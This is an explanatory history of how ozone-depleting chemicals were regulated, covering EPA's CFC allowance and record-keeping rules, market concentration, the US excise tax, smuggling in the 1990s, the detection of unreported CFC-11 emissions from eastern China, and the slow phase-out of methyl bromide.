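EPA wanted several independent records of the same output. Besides the raw-material logs and the continuous reactor readings, it leaned towards requiring each plant to keep daily records of how much it made and who bought it. Makers would send EPA a summary and their total sales every month, and tell it each year how much they planned to make at each plant.

Raw material use is a useful check on a plant's reported CFC output because chemistry limits how much CFC the materials can yield. Factories make CFC-12 by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrofluoric acid, and a tonne of carbon tetrachloride can produce at most about 0.79 tonnes of CFC-12. If a plant used 1,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and reported only 400 tonnes of CFC-12, an inspector would want to know what happened to the rest of the carbon tetrachloride. The plant might have made something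 else, so EPA also asked for the output of HCFC-22 and CFC-116, two unregulated compounds that some of these plants could also make.

To check imports and exports, EPA asked for copies of the forms that traders already filed with the government. It could compare these with the companies' own reports and with what other countries reported to the treaty's secretariat. If an exporter claimed credit for 50 tonnes, some manufacturer's sales records would also have to show that the exporter had bought 50 tonnes.

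A company might rather lose its records than hand over ones that showed a violation. EPA therefore proposed that it could assume a plant had run at full capacity if the plant's records were missing or late. Keeping good records took little extra work, because manufacturers already recorded their output once a shift.

A company could stay within the yearly limit for eleven months and exceed it in the twelfth, when EPA had little time left to react. The agency considered checking the previous twelve months at the end of every month, but decided to start with the simple yearly limit and reserve the stricter test for companies that broke the rules or made monitoring difficult.

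### What the final rule kept

The final rule of August 1988 kept most of this design but called the rights "allowances". Makers still needed both kinds to produce. They could trade allowances and earn more by proving exports, but they could not save unused ones for the next year. EPA required makers and importers to keep records and to report quarterly instead of monthly. It is unclear from EPA's short account of the 1988 reporting duties whether makers also had to log reactor temperature and pressure. EPA's 1992 rule covered daily record-keeping by makers and importers.

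Customs forms were especially useful for verifying importers' reports and finding shipments not covered by allowances. EPA held the "importer of record" named on the form responsible for having enough allowances. Customs brokers complained that they often put their own names on forms for shipments that belonged to others. The agency refused to change the definition because it relied on the forms for these checks. A broker could insist that the owner's name go on the form.

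The system became more complicated when the treaty added carbon tetrachloride. More than 81 percent of the American supply went into making CFCs, and the limits did not count a chemical that a factory converted entirely into another. To check that buyers did this, EPA also required records from the companies that used carbon tetrachloride as a raw material.

### The trouble with five makers

The Federal Trade Commission's economists were uneasy about a market with so few makers. Their comment of November 1988 lists each company's share of the CFC consumption allowances. Squaring the shares gives the HHI:

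| Company | Share (percent) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 45.88 | 2,105 |
| Allied-Signal | 24.38 | 594 |
| Pennwalt | 12.58 | 158 |
| Kaiser | 9.09 | 83 |
| Racon | 4.43 | 20 |
| Eight importers | 3.64 in total | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **2,965** |

The Federal Trade Commission comment gives 2,958, a difference too small to matter. At either score, the market was about as concentrated as one with 3.4 equal-sized companies. Both scores are less than half that for lead additives in 1999, but five makers still produced all but a few percent of the supply.

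The economists' main worry was hoarding, in which a company leaves allowances unused to raise the price of the units it sells. This is profitable only for a large company. Suppose each unit sold earns $2 above cost, and leaving one allowance unused raises the market price by 5 cents. A company with 46 allowances that leaves one unused loses $2 but gains 5 cents on each of the other 45 units, or $2.25. A company with 4 allowances would lose $2 and gain only 15 cents. The economists suggested that EPA keep the power to take unused allowances from hoarders and give them to other companies.

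Hoarding allowances would have hurt customers but not the ozone layer. Allowances expired at the end of each year, so each unused one meant one less kilogram of CFCs produced.

EPA's fear that the windfall would slow work on substitutes mattered more for the environment, and the economists shared it. The companies best able to develop substitutes held the allowances, which would lose value if substitutes reduced demand for CFCs. The economists did not expect research to stop, because each maker also had to fear that a rival would develop a substitute first. But with only five makers, a company that delayed had fewer rivals to fear.

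EPA's range for the windfall came from four assumptions about how quickly customers would adopt cheap ways to save CFCs:

| Customers' response | Price rise by 1994, per kilogram | Windfall, 1989–2000 | Real cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as it pays | $2.21 | $1,975 million | $689 million |
| Moderate delay | $3.50 | $2,516 million | $1,146 million |
| Moderate to major delay | $3.70 | $2,757 million | $1,628 million |
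| Major delay | $5.48 | $5,703 million | $1,850 million |

These figures are present values in 1985 dollars and include halons. They show that makers would gain most if their customers were slow to change. A maker that knew of a cheap way to use less CFC would have had little reason to advertise it.

EPA also considered an argument that the estimates were too high because makers might share out the limited supply among their regular customers and raise prices only gradually. The agency thought makers would still collect close to $1 billion or more over ten years. Lower prices would also make it harder for expensive substitutes to compete.

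### Auctions, fees and a tax

The Federal Trade Commission's economists wanted EPA to auction the allowances. The government would then collect the allowances' value, and companies would have no reason to lobby for a larger free share. Critics feared that speculators would push up the price and that large firms would outbid small ones. Some argued that CFC makers needed the windfall from free allowances to pay for research on substitutes. The economists replied that a company with a promising product can use its own funds or raise money from banks or investors, and that a windfall does not make an unprofitable product worth developing.

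As they acknowledged, an auction would not have prevented hoarding, because a large maker could buy the allowances and leave them unused. EPA had suggested limiting how many allowances any one company could acquire.

EPA could instead have charged a fee for each allowance. To take exactly the whole windfall, it would have needed to know each maker's cost of producing an extra kilogram, which the makers would have had reason to exaggerate. A fee set too low would have left them with part of the windfall, and one set too high would have cut output below the limit. The economists counted that lower output as a cost, although it would have helped the ozone layer.

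Both plans raised a legal question, because only Congress can levy taxes in the United States and EPA was unsure whether it could collect billions of dollars through an auction or a fee. The Department of Justice believed that EPA could hold an auction. EPA had also described a "zero revenue auction" that might avoid the problem. Each company would start with a provisional quota and state how many allowances it would want at various prices. EPA would find the price at which total demand matched the limit, charge each company that price for every allowance in its final quota, and pay it the same price for every allowance in its provisional one. At $2 an allowance, a company that went from 20 allowances to 15 would receive $10, and one that went from 10 to 15 would pay $10. The government would keep none of the money, so if CFC makers took part, they would keep the windfall as a group.

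Congress imposed an excise tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, which took effect in January 1990. The tax began at $1.37 a pound, or about $3 a kilogram, for CFC-11 and CFC-12, and was lower for CFCs that did less damage to the ozone layer. Manufacturers and importers paid it, so the tax authorities also had only a few companies to deal with.

The effect of such a tax depends on how scarce the quota has made the chemical. Suppose a kilogram costs $1.50 to make and the quota has raised its price to $5. A $3 tax takes most of the maker's $3.50 windfall, but customers pay no more than before, because the price already reflects what they will pay for the limited supply. If the quota has raised the price only to $3, the tax is larger than the $1.50 windfall, so makers have to charge more and customers buy less. The tax then holds output below the quota.

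### American output from 1986 to 1996

The second case seems closer to what happened in the early 1990s. UNEP's *US Production of Group I CFCs* gives American output of the five original CFCs, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, but has no figures for 1987 or 1988.

| Year | Weighted tonnes | Percent of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 311,021 | 100 |
| 1989 | 320,436 | 103 |
| 1990 | 199,697 | 64 |
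| 1991 | 172,164 | 55 |
| 1992 | 152,730 | 49 |
| 1993 | 127,712 | 41 |
| 1994 | 78,208 | 25 |
| 1995 | 34,728 | 11 |
| 1996 | 676 | 0.2 |

CFC output in 1989 was slightly above the 1986 level, which the rules permitted because the freeze began in July. Output fell by 38 percent the next year, although makers could still have produced as much as in 1986. The Clean Air Act cut the limit to 85 percent of the 1986 level in 1991 and 80 percent in 1992, but output was far lower than the limit in both years.

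The quota therefore cannot have forced most of this early decline. The tax began in the same year as the steepest fall, and electronics firms were already giving up CFC-113. Makers and customers also knew that the parties had agreed in June 1990 to end production by 2000. Annual totals cannot show how much each of these mattered. Hoarding would also have left allowances unused, but with so many customers leaving, weak demand is the simpler explanation. An allowance that nobody needs is worth little, so the quota probably earned the makers much less in these years than EPA had predicted.

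The limit later fell to the level of actual output. In November 1992, in Copenhagen, the parties agreed to cut CFCs to a quarter of their 1986 level from 1994 and to end production by 1996, with small exceptions. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) changed the American schedule. Output in 1994 was 25.1 percent of the 1986 figure, almost exactly at the new limit, and by 1996 it had nearly stopped. Owners of older cars still wanted CFC-12 for their air conditioners, and smugglers found buyers for it, so legal production ended more because of the law than because of a lack of customers.

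## CFC plants in developing countries, smuggling and the hidden CFC-11 of eastern China

By 1996 the original CFC makers had almost stopped producing for their home markets, but developing countries could legally make CFCs until 2010. China had by then become the world's largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals. Richer countries paid listed Chinese factories to close, and they did. Meanwhile, smugglers carried CFCs from places where they were legal and cheap to places where they were scarce. In about 2013, someone in eastern China began making large amounts of CFC-11 that no government reported.

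### Paying factories to close

The developing countries with later deadlines are called "Article 5 countries". In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays these countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. A committee of 14 countries decides what to finance. According to DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, the committee did not approve funding easily. At its third meeting it rejected every work programme proposed by the agencies spending the money, because the plans were confusing and overlapped.

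China was the Fund's largest task. Its use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by more than 12 percent a year from 1986 to 1997, and in 1997 its factories made about 95,800 tonnes, according to the World Bank (2014), which managed much of the spending there. The Bank's early projects in China paid companies one at a time to stop making or using the chemicals. This was slow and expensive, and nobody could control the national total. The Fund could pay for one foam maker to switch to another chemical while a new foam maker opened nearby and used the old one.

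In 1997 the Bank and the Chinese government switched to a separate plan for each sector. The ten sectors included CFC production, halons, foam and car air conditioning. Each year, companies offered to give up a set amount at a set price, and those that asked for the least per kilogram received contracts. If one company asked for $2 million to give up 1,000 tonnes a year and another asked for $1.5 million to give up 500 tonnes, the first would win, because its price was $2 a kilogram rather than $3. The Bank paid according to results, and each sector had its own system for checking them.

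In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production. India had only four CFC producers. Both agreements capped output each year, with the cap falling to zero by 2010. China closed its last six CFC plants on 1 July 2007, two and a half years early. The Fund spent $440 million across ten sectors in China, so most of the money went to other chemicals and to the companies that used them.

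With so few factories, the Fund could know exactly what it was paying for. An inspector could visit six plants and see whether they were still running. To pay the users instead, the Fund would have had to find every foam maker and refrigerator factory in a country where these businesses were scattered and growing fast.

A short list can cost the buyer more, though, because the owners of the last few plants face little competition in the bidding. They can hold out for a higher price, particularly if the country will miss its treaty deadline unless they agree.

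China and the Fund later used much the same method for HCFCs, the chemicals that replaced CFCs in many uses. China had more than 90 percent of developing countries' capacity to make them, according to IGSD, an environmental policy institute. According to the World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014), the Fund supported the first stage with a $95 million grant, released only in return for verified yearly cuts in production. The aim was to remove 47,000 tonnes of annual output by 2015, at about $2 per kilogram.

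The full agreement is worth up to $380 million and runs to 2030. It also covers unused factory capacity in China, according to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013). Idle capacity matters because an idle plant can restart, and its owner has more reason to restart it as other plants close and the price rises.

The Fund still pays for such work. In November 2026 the parties allocated it $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

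### The black market of the 1990s

The later deadlines that persuaded developing countries to join the treaty also gave smugglers a supply of CFCs. From 1996, a factory in Mexico could still legally make CFC-12, while one across the border in the United States could not, apart from small exceptions. DeSombre writes that some makers in rich countries, besides their permitted exports to developing countries, set up joint ventures there to keep making the chemicals. Much of the smuggled material seems to have come from Russia, which counted as a developed country but was in economic crisis and had received extra time to stop production.

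Taxes widened the price gap. By 1995 the American tax had reached $5.35 a pound for the most common CFCs, almost four times its starting rate. In the mid-1990s many of the taxed chemicals cost three times as much in the United States as they would have without the tax. A smuggler who brought in a standard 30-pound cylinder avoided about $160 in tax alone. By raising prices, the tax helped reduce legal consumption but also made illegal imports more profitable.

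Most of the smuggled gas went into car air conditioners. About 90 percent of American cars had one, and converting an older model to a new coolant cost between $200 and $800. A car's system holds roughly a kilogram of coolant, so the owner of an old car might save money by delaying the conversion, even after paying many times the former price of CFC-12. Garages that bought on the black market could undercut honest competitors and make up to $2,000 from a canister.

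CFCs were also easy to smuggle because they are stable and not very toxic. DeSombre describes several methods:

- An importer declared that a cargo was only passing through an American port on its way to another country, which exempted it from the tax, and then sold it in the United States.
- Exporters labelled newly made CFCs as recycled, which buyers could still legally import. Chemical tests could hardly tell the two apart, and some of the exporting countries had no recycling plants.
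- People bought cylinders in Mexico or Canada and drove them over the border.

Unlike heroin, CFC-12 was not always illegal, so a customs officer who found it had to work out whether it was new, where it was going and whether anyone had paid the tax. Border officials also had to choose between looking for CFCs and looking for drugs or victims of human trafficking, according to *Implementation & International Monitoring on the Example of Ozone*, a set of law course notes from the University of South Carolina. The ban did not seem urgent, because many people associated CFCs with hair spray.

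Estimates of the trade's size are rough. By value, CFCs were second only to narcotics among goods smuggled through some American ports. Industry sources thought in 1995 that up to 20 percent of the CFCs in use might have come from the black market. Legal makers had a reason to give a high figure because they were losing sales to smugglers. "Up to 20 percent" could also mean much less.

It is also unclear how much smuggling harmed the ozone layer. DeSombre points out that the concentration of one of the two main CFCs did not change during the 1990s and that the other increased. But CFCs last for decades in the air, and old refrigerators and foams were still leaking, so concentrations would have stayed high without any smuggling. A cylinder made legally in Mexico and smuggled to California was already in Mexico's production figures. It added to the world's total only if the factory made more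 because of smugglers' demand. Over the following two decades, CFC-12 in the atmosphere declined, consistent with falling production.

In 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for imports and exports, so that officials in one country could check a cargo against records in another. DeSombre expected smuggling to fade anyway, because the cars that used CFCs would wear out and new ones didn't use them. Large companies mostly avoided the black market because they feared the tax authorities and because smuggled CFCs often contained impurities that could damage an expensive cooling system.

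Better factory inspections would have done little to stop this trade, because much of the gas left the factory legally and the crime took place later, at a port or border. To prevent it, governments would have had to either end production everywhere at about the same time, which developing countries would not have accepted, or settle for a smaller price gap and a slower switch to substitutes.

### CFC-11 that declined too slowly

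Countries reported making almost no CFC-11 after 2006, and all production for uses that release the gas was supposed to end by 2010. That left the "bank", about 1.42 million tonnes still trapped in old foam and equipment in 2008. As the bank leaked away, emissions should have fallen a little each year.

Scientists can check this without asking any company. CFC-11 has no natural source, and sunlight in the stratosphere destroys it at a known, slow rate. They can therefore calculate the world's emissions from the amount in the air:

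emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

From 2002 to 2012, the concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year, or about 0.85 percent, which implies an average concentration of around 247 parts per trillion. One part per trillion of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,400 tonnes, so the air held roughly 6 million tonnes. CFC-11 has an average lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 105,000 tonnes would break down each year. But the total fell by only about 51,000 tonnes a year, so new emissions must have replaced the other 54,000.

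In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reached the same figure with a more careful model, which divides the atmosphere into three large boxes and follows the gas as it moves between them. They put emissions at 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012, give or take 3,000. This was already odd, because emissions should have fallen as the bank shrank. Then the decline in concentration slowed by about half. They estimated average emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

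The amount of CFC-11 in the air kept falling each year, which may be why the problem was easy to miss. Natural processes remove about 2 percent of it annually (Associated Press, 2018), so the concentration can keep falling while emissions rise.

CFC-11 could have declined more slowly even if no one was making it. If winds had carried less of it up to the stratosphere, where it breaks down, the concentration near the ground would have fallen more slowly without any new emissions. Montzka and colleagues tested this with two detailed models of the atmosphere that used the actual weather of those years. The simulated concentration fell too fast when they held emissions constant after 2012, and too slowly when they put in the full increase from the box model. They concluded that changes in the winds could account for up to half of the apparent increase, so the true rise might have been only 6,500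 tonnes a year.

The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres also pointed to new emissions, growing by 50 percent after 2012. Most industry is in the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes months to mix across the equator, so a new source raises concentrations more in the north than in the south. In the simulations with constant emissions, the difference did not grow, regardless of changes in the winds.

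The other clue came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from Asia in autumn. Since 2009, the levels of several industrial pollutants in that air, including HCFC-22 and the solvent dichloromethane, had risen and fallen together. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them. Weather models traced the more polluted samples back to eastern Asia.

The old bank was another possible source. Demolishing buildings breaks up foam and releases the gas, but wealthy countries had installed most of the CFC-11 foam of the 1970s, so such a release should have appeared there first, and American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. The bank alone could explain the figures only if the share leaking out each year had doubled in 15 years. Factories can also produce CFC-11 by accident when they make other chemicals, but Montzka and colleagues expected the amount to be small and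 thought most plants would capture it. The team concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist not involved in the work, called it "rogue production".

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which country the gas came from. Stations at Gosan, on a South Korean island, and Hateruma, on a small Japanese one, could narrow it down because they are closer and lie downwind of China's east coast for part of the year. When polluted air passed over them, the CFC-11 concentration jumped for a few hours or days, and these jumps grew larger after 2012. Measurements from stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed signs of falling regional emissions, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

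Scientists then ran weather models to work out where each plume had been. If the jumps are large when the wind has crossed Shandong and small when it has crossed Japan, the source is probably in or near Shandong. With several years of measurements, a computer can search for the emissions map that best reproduces the jumps and the quiet periods.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (± 3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. This increase made up roughly 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Some of the scientists wrote in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that most of eastern China's increase came from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces.

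Nobody has located the rest with confidence. The two stations can clearly detect emissions from only part of China, where about 35 percent of its people live. Other parts of Asia, Africa and South America have few stations or none, so a new source there could add to the global total without being located.

### What investigators and inspectors found

The air measurements could not show which industry was responsible. The *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had investigated on the ground and reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were still using CFC-11, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Chinese authorities inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019, closed some illegal plants and announced tougher enforcement. But the inspectors found little CFC-11 production compared with the rise in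 emissions.

The gap is even wider than it looks, because most of the CFC-11 in insulating foam stays there for years. Industry estimates suggest that factories lose 4 to 10 percent of the gas while making it and another 17 to 50 percent while blowing the foam. At the highest rates, about 55 percent of new CFC-11 escapes early, so 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions would require about 24,000 tonnes of production. At the lowest rates, about 20 percent escapes, and the same emissions would require about 64,000 tonnes.

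Estimates that also allow for the expected decline of the old bank range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes of hidden output a year between 2013 and 2018. Developing countries' reported production of CFC-11 peaked in the late 1990s at less than 50,000 tonnes. The unreported factories may have made as much CFC-11 as the developing world's whole legal industry once did. Either inspectors missed a great many small plants or there were larger ones that the public never heard about, but the air measurements cannot show which.

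There is reason to think that eastern China made CFC-11 as well as using it. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process also yields some CFC-12. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* notes that emissions of both carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 were unexpectedly high in the region. A foam maker using imported CFC-11 would have had little reason to release either chemical.

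### How emissions fell

The rise ended quickly, and by early 2020 atmospheric CFC-11 was declining by about 1 percent a year, faster than in any year since regular measurements began in the 1970s. At Mauna Loa in the autumn of 2019, CFC-11 no longer rose and fell with the other Asian pollutants, although those pollutants still rose and fell together.

Estimated CFC-11 emissions, in tonnes a year:

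| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 69,000 ± 10,000 | about 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

These world figures include a correction for changing winds, which the original box model lacked. Even with the correction, the rise from the first period to the second is 13,000 tonnes, give or take 7,000. The drop from 2018 to 2019 is 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000. Each total has a margin of 10,000 tonnes, largely because of uncertainty about how long CFC-11 lasts in the air. A different lifetime would raise or lower all three totals together, so scientists know the changes better than the totals.

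Eastern China accounts for about 60 percent of the global fall, give or take 30 percentage points. Emissions probably fell elsewhere too, perhaps because other countries also tightened enforcement or because Chinese factories had supplied foreign customers. The pandemic cannot explain the fall, because emissions had fallen back to their earlier level before the end of 2019.

The timing only partly supports the idea that publicity after the first paper in May 2018 caused the decline. In eastern China, emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Some owners may have stopped before the news broke. Scientists had discussed the strange figures at conferences in 2016, so officials could have heard about them early, but nothing public shows that they acted at that time.

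The hidden factories left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in the world's foam and equipment, adding 6 to 45 percent to the amount already stored there. This extra CFC-11 will leak out over decades, even though production has stopped. If production does not resume, the effect on the ozone layer should be small, since the extra chlorine would be less than 2.5 percent of what other gases already put into the air. Had the high emissions continued, the extra chlorine in 2100 would have been at least five times as much.

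### Why the reports missed it

The treaty relies on each country to report its production, and countries rely on their companies for the figures. Licensed companies have a reason to report because they could lose their licences, but illegal plants don't report. The World Bank's inspections could confirm that the factories on the Fund's list had closed, but they didn't reveal factories that had never been on it. By the 2010s regulators no longer knew how many CFC factories there were.

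New producers could enter the market because CFC-11 is an old product, made from bulk chemicals without secret technology, and foam makers that had used it before would know how to use it again. The large companies had left the market for good, but that did not stop a small plant from supplying nearby customers. An illegal plant only had to cover its costs for a few years before inspectors found it.

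Atmospheric measurements provided a check that no company could falsify. CFC-11 emissions began to rise around 2013, the first paper appeared five years later, and the map of eastern China took another year. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* calls the quick detection of the new CFC-11 an important scientific success, though "quick" is generous. Much of the delay was unavoidable, because a change of about 1 part per trillion a year can come from the weather, and scientists needed several years of data to rule that out.

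Even then, measurements from the stations could narrow the source to a group of provinces, but not to a factory. Finding the factories took police or inspectors who were willing to look. In the CFC-11 case, the Chinese government was willing to send them, at least once the evidence was public. If it had refused, other countries could have restricted trade or withheld money, but they could not have entered the plants.

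The network of stations also has large gaps. In November 2026 the parties discussed adding stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them, according to the Ozone Secretariat. At the same meeting, they also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade, including better licensing and reporting.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, used more recent air measurements as evidence that China's phase-out of that gas has succeeded. But the treaty still lets factories make CFCs as raw materials for other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, examine the emissions that this exemption allows. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline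 suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* also presents evidence that suggests CFC production is missing from the official figures, in the industry that makes the substitutes. Those factories are large, licensed and known to regulators, and the weakness is in what the rules require them to count.

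## Methyl bromide: few makers and a slow phase-out

Methyl bromide is a gas that growers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. It also destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol has limited it since the 1990s. Only two American companies made it when the limits began, and EPA gave them production allowances much like those for CFCs. Production for most uses was due to stop at the start of 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions, very large at first, for another twelve years. Methyl bromide did not disappear faster than CFCs even though it had fewer makers, so having few makers is not enough to end a product quickly.

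### What growers used it for

Methyl bromide kills fungi, weeds, insects, rodents and nematodes (tiny roundworms), so one treatment replaced several. Growers injected it about two feet deep and covered the field with plastic sheets, but between 50 and 95 percent of it eventually reached the air, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. Traders also fumigated logs, grapes and other goods with it to avoid carrying pests between countries.

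Growers had alternatives, but few worked everywhere. Steam, for example, suits only certain soils and pests. A grower who gave up methyl bromide might need another fumigant, resistant varieties, crop rotation or some combination of these, and risked a poor harvest if the replacement failed.

In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes of methyl bromide, almost 40 percent of the world total. About half of that went on tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California, according to *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010). Because the main users grew two crops in two states, they were far easier to organise than refrigerator owners, who had little else in common.

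### Two makers

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances* gives Great Lakes Chemical 19,945,788 kilograms a year and Ethyl Corporation, better known for TEL, 8,233,894. These figures are the companies' 1991 output. Great Lakes therefore had 70.8 percent of American production and Ethyl 29.2 percent:

HHI = 70.8² + 29.2² ≈ 5,860

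The index for CFCs was just under 3,000 in 1988 when calculated from consumption allowances, which importers also held. Calculated from the production allowances in the same regulation, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, it was about 3,400. The methyl bromide market was much more concentrated on either comparison. The main makers abroad included two French companies and an Israeli one.

EPA had only two makers to regulate, so it could apply each cut by multiplying each company's baseline production by a percentage. When the limit fell to 30 percent of baseline in 2003, Great Lakes could make 5,984 tonnes and Ethyl 2,470. Both could also make an extra 15 percent for developing countries, which had until 2015 to phase out methyl bromide.

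Exports were harder to track. EPA wanted to base the later export allowances on what each company had shipped to developing countries from 1995 to 1998, but in 2002 it still could not confirm the amounts. American companies had sent large quantities through Belgium, and only some of that gas went on to developing countries.

### How the deadline became 2005

At first the United States wanted to move faster than most countries. Its Clean Air Act required a quick end to any chemical that did as much damage to ozone as methyl bromide, and EPA set a domestic deadline of 2001. In 1992 American negotiators proposed that all developed countries phase it out by 2000. France and Israel, which both had large makers, opposed any international restriction, and the parties agreed only to a freeze at the 1991 level.

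In 1995 the parties set a 2010 phase-out deadline for developed countries, and in 1997 they brought it forward to 2005. They also agreed on cuts to 75 percent of the 1991 level in 1999, 50 percent in 2001 and 30 percent in 2003. In October 1998 Congress barred the EPA from ending production before 2005, which gave American growers four more years than the existing rule allowed. Gareau believes competition explains much of the delay, because an earlier American ban would have let European growers keep using the gas after their American rivals had stopped.

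### The critical-use exemptions

The 1997 agreement allowed exemptions for "critical" uses. A use qualified if losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The government requesting the exemption judged for itself whether the disruption would be significant. The test for CFCs was stricter, and strawberry growing could hardly have passed it, because a use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society.

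Governments and observers expected the exemptions to be tiny, according to NRDC's *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*. The American requests were not. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), by the treaty's expert advisers, gives the amounts for each country:

| Year | US request (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) | Approved, as percent of 1991 US consumption | US share of developed countries' exemptions (percent) |
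|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 37 | 60 |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 26 | 74 |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 17 | 81 |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 8 | 88 |
| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 2 | 92 |
| 2015 | 377 | 377 | 1.5 | 91 |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 0.9 | 87 |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The phase-out barely changed the permitted supply of methyl bromide in its first year. In 2005, American companies made or imported 7,613 tonnes for exempted uses, compared with a limit of about 7,660 tonnes in 2004. Growers and other users consumed 7,170 tonnes of that amount.

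US companies also held a stockpile of 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004, more than growers had asked for in the whole of 2005. The parties had agreed to allow new production only if stocks were insufficient, but private distributors owned the gas. EPA later pointed out that it could not compel them to sell, and that the stocks were spread across the country while the remaining users were increasingly in California.

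The exemptions also removed much of the convenience of regulating so few makers. Unlike CFC users under the quota, methyl bromide users had to apply for an exemption, sector by sector. EPA assessed their alternatives and likely losses and consulted the Department of Agriculture, and the State Department sent a request to the treaty's secretariat. The expert advisers reviewed it, the parties agreed on an amount by consensus, and EPA wrote a rule. Each round took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. EPA then had only to divide the total among a few suppliers, four of them for 2016.

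### Why methyl bromide differed from CFCs

Gareau attributes the contrast with CFCs partly to the makers' interests. Unlike DuPont, the methyl bromide companies had no substitutes to sell. Jonathan Banks, who co-chaired the treaty's expert committee on methyl bromide, said the industry "has no business interest in alternatives".

The makers also sat on that committee from the start, and it struggled to agree. In 1994 it identified alternatives for more than 90 percent of the methyl bromide used in 1991, but manufacturers and many users attacked the report. A year later, most members thought production could fall by half by 2001, while some thought it could end altogether and others thought it could fall by only a few percent. In 1998 the committee reported alternatives for 95 percent of uses. In 2003 it found alternatives feasible for all strawberries and tomatoes, but the United States cited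 studies from particular sites to argue otherwise.

Much of that dispute was about money. Economists at the University of California, Davis, with funding from the California Strawberry Commission, calculated that some growers would lose income and market share. Other economists thought the exemption request for strawberries had greatly overstated growers' eventual costs, and that society as a whole would gain from a ban. Both could be right, since a ban can benefit a country and still hurt some of its farmers. The exemption test gave more weight to the farmers' losses.

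Growers particularly feared foreign competition. In 2003 China overtook the United States as a supplier of frozen strawberries to Japan. But Chinese growers used very little methyl bromide, so their advantage can't have come from the gas. Gareau thinks the costs of land and labour mattered more.

The growers also had their government's support. When the parties refused the American request in Nairobi in November 2003, the US delegate warned that this "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" supporting its work in international bodies. Gareau calls this a threat to leave the treaty. That goes further than the delegate's words, but other governments had reason to worry. The parties held a special meeting in March 2004 and reached a compromise with separate limits on use and new production, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental negotiations.

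The makers' lack of substitutes is the least convincing of these explanations on its own, because it explains why they opposed a ban but not why they succeeded. By comparison, developed countries stopped making halons in 1994, before chemical substitutes were fully on the market, because users could rely on large existing stocks and waste less. Great Lakes had made halons too, so the government could clearly regulate the company when it wanted to.

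The European Union is a better test of the political explanation. The parties approved exemptions of 4,393 tonnes for it in 2005, 245 tonnes in 2008 and none from 2009. From 2005 to 2008 its exemptions fell by 94 percent, while American ones fell by 44 percent. Differences in crops, soils and pests may account for some of the gap. But French makers had much the same reasons to resist as Great Lakes and Ethyl, and the EU still gave up its exemptions sooner than the United States did. It had decided in 1999 to end consumption in 2005 and had argued for a stricter exemption test.

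### How the exemptions ended

When Gareau wrote in 2010, American exemptions were still more than 3,000 tonnes a year, but they nearly vanished over the next six years. From 2005 to 2016 the parties approved a total of about 41,900 tonnes for the United States, about 20 months' supply at the 1991 rate of use. The delay was long, but it involved much less methyl bromide than continued production would have.

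In the early years, exemptions fell faster than growers gave up methyl bromide, because some growers were using up old stocks. But by the end of 2014 only 158 tonnes of the stockpile remained, and exemptions were still shrinking. By then, growers must have switched to other methods or stopped growing the crops that needed the gas.

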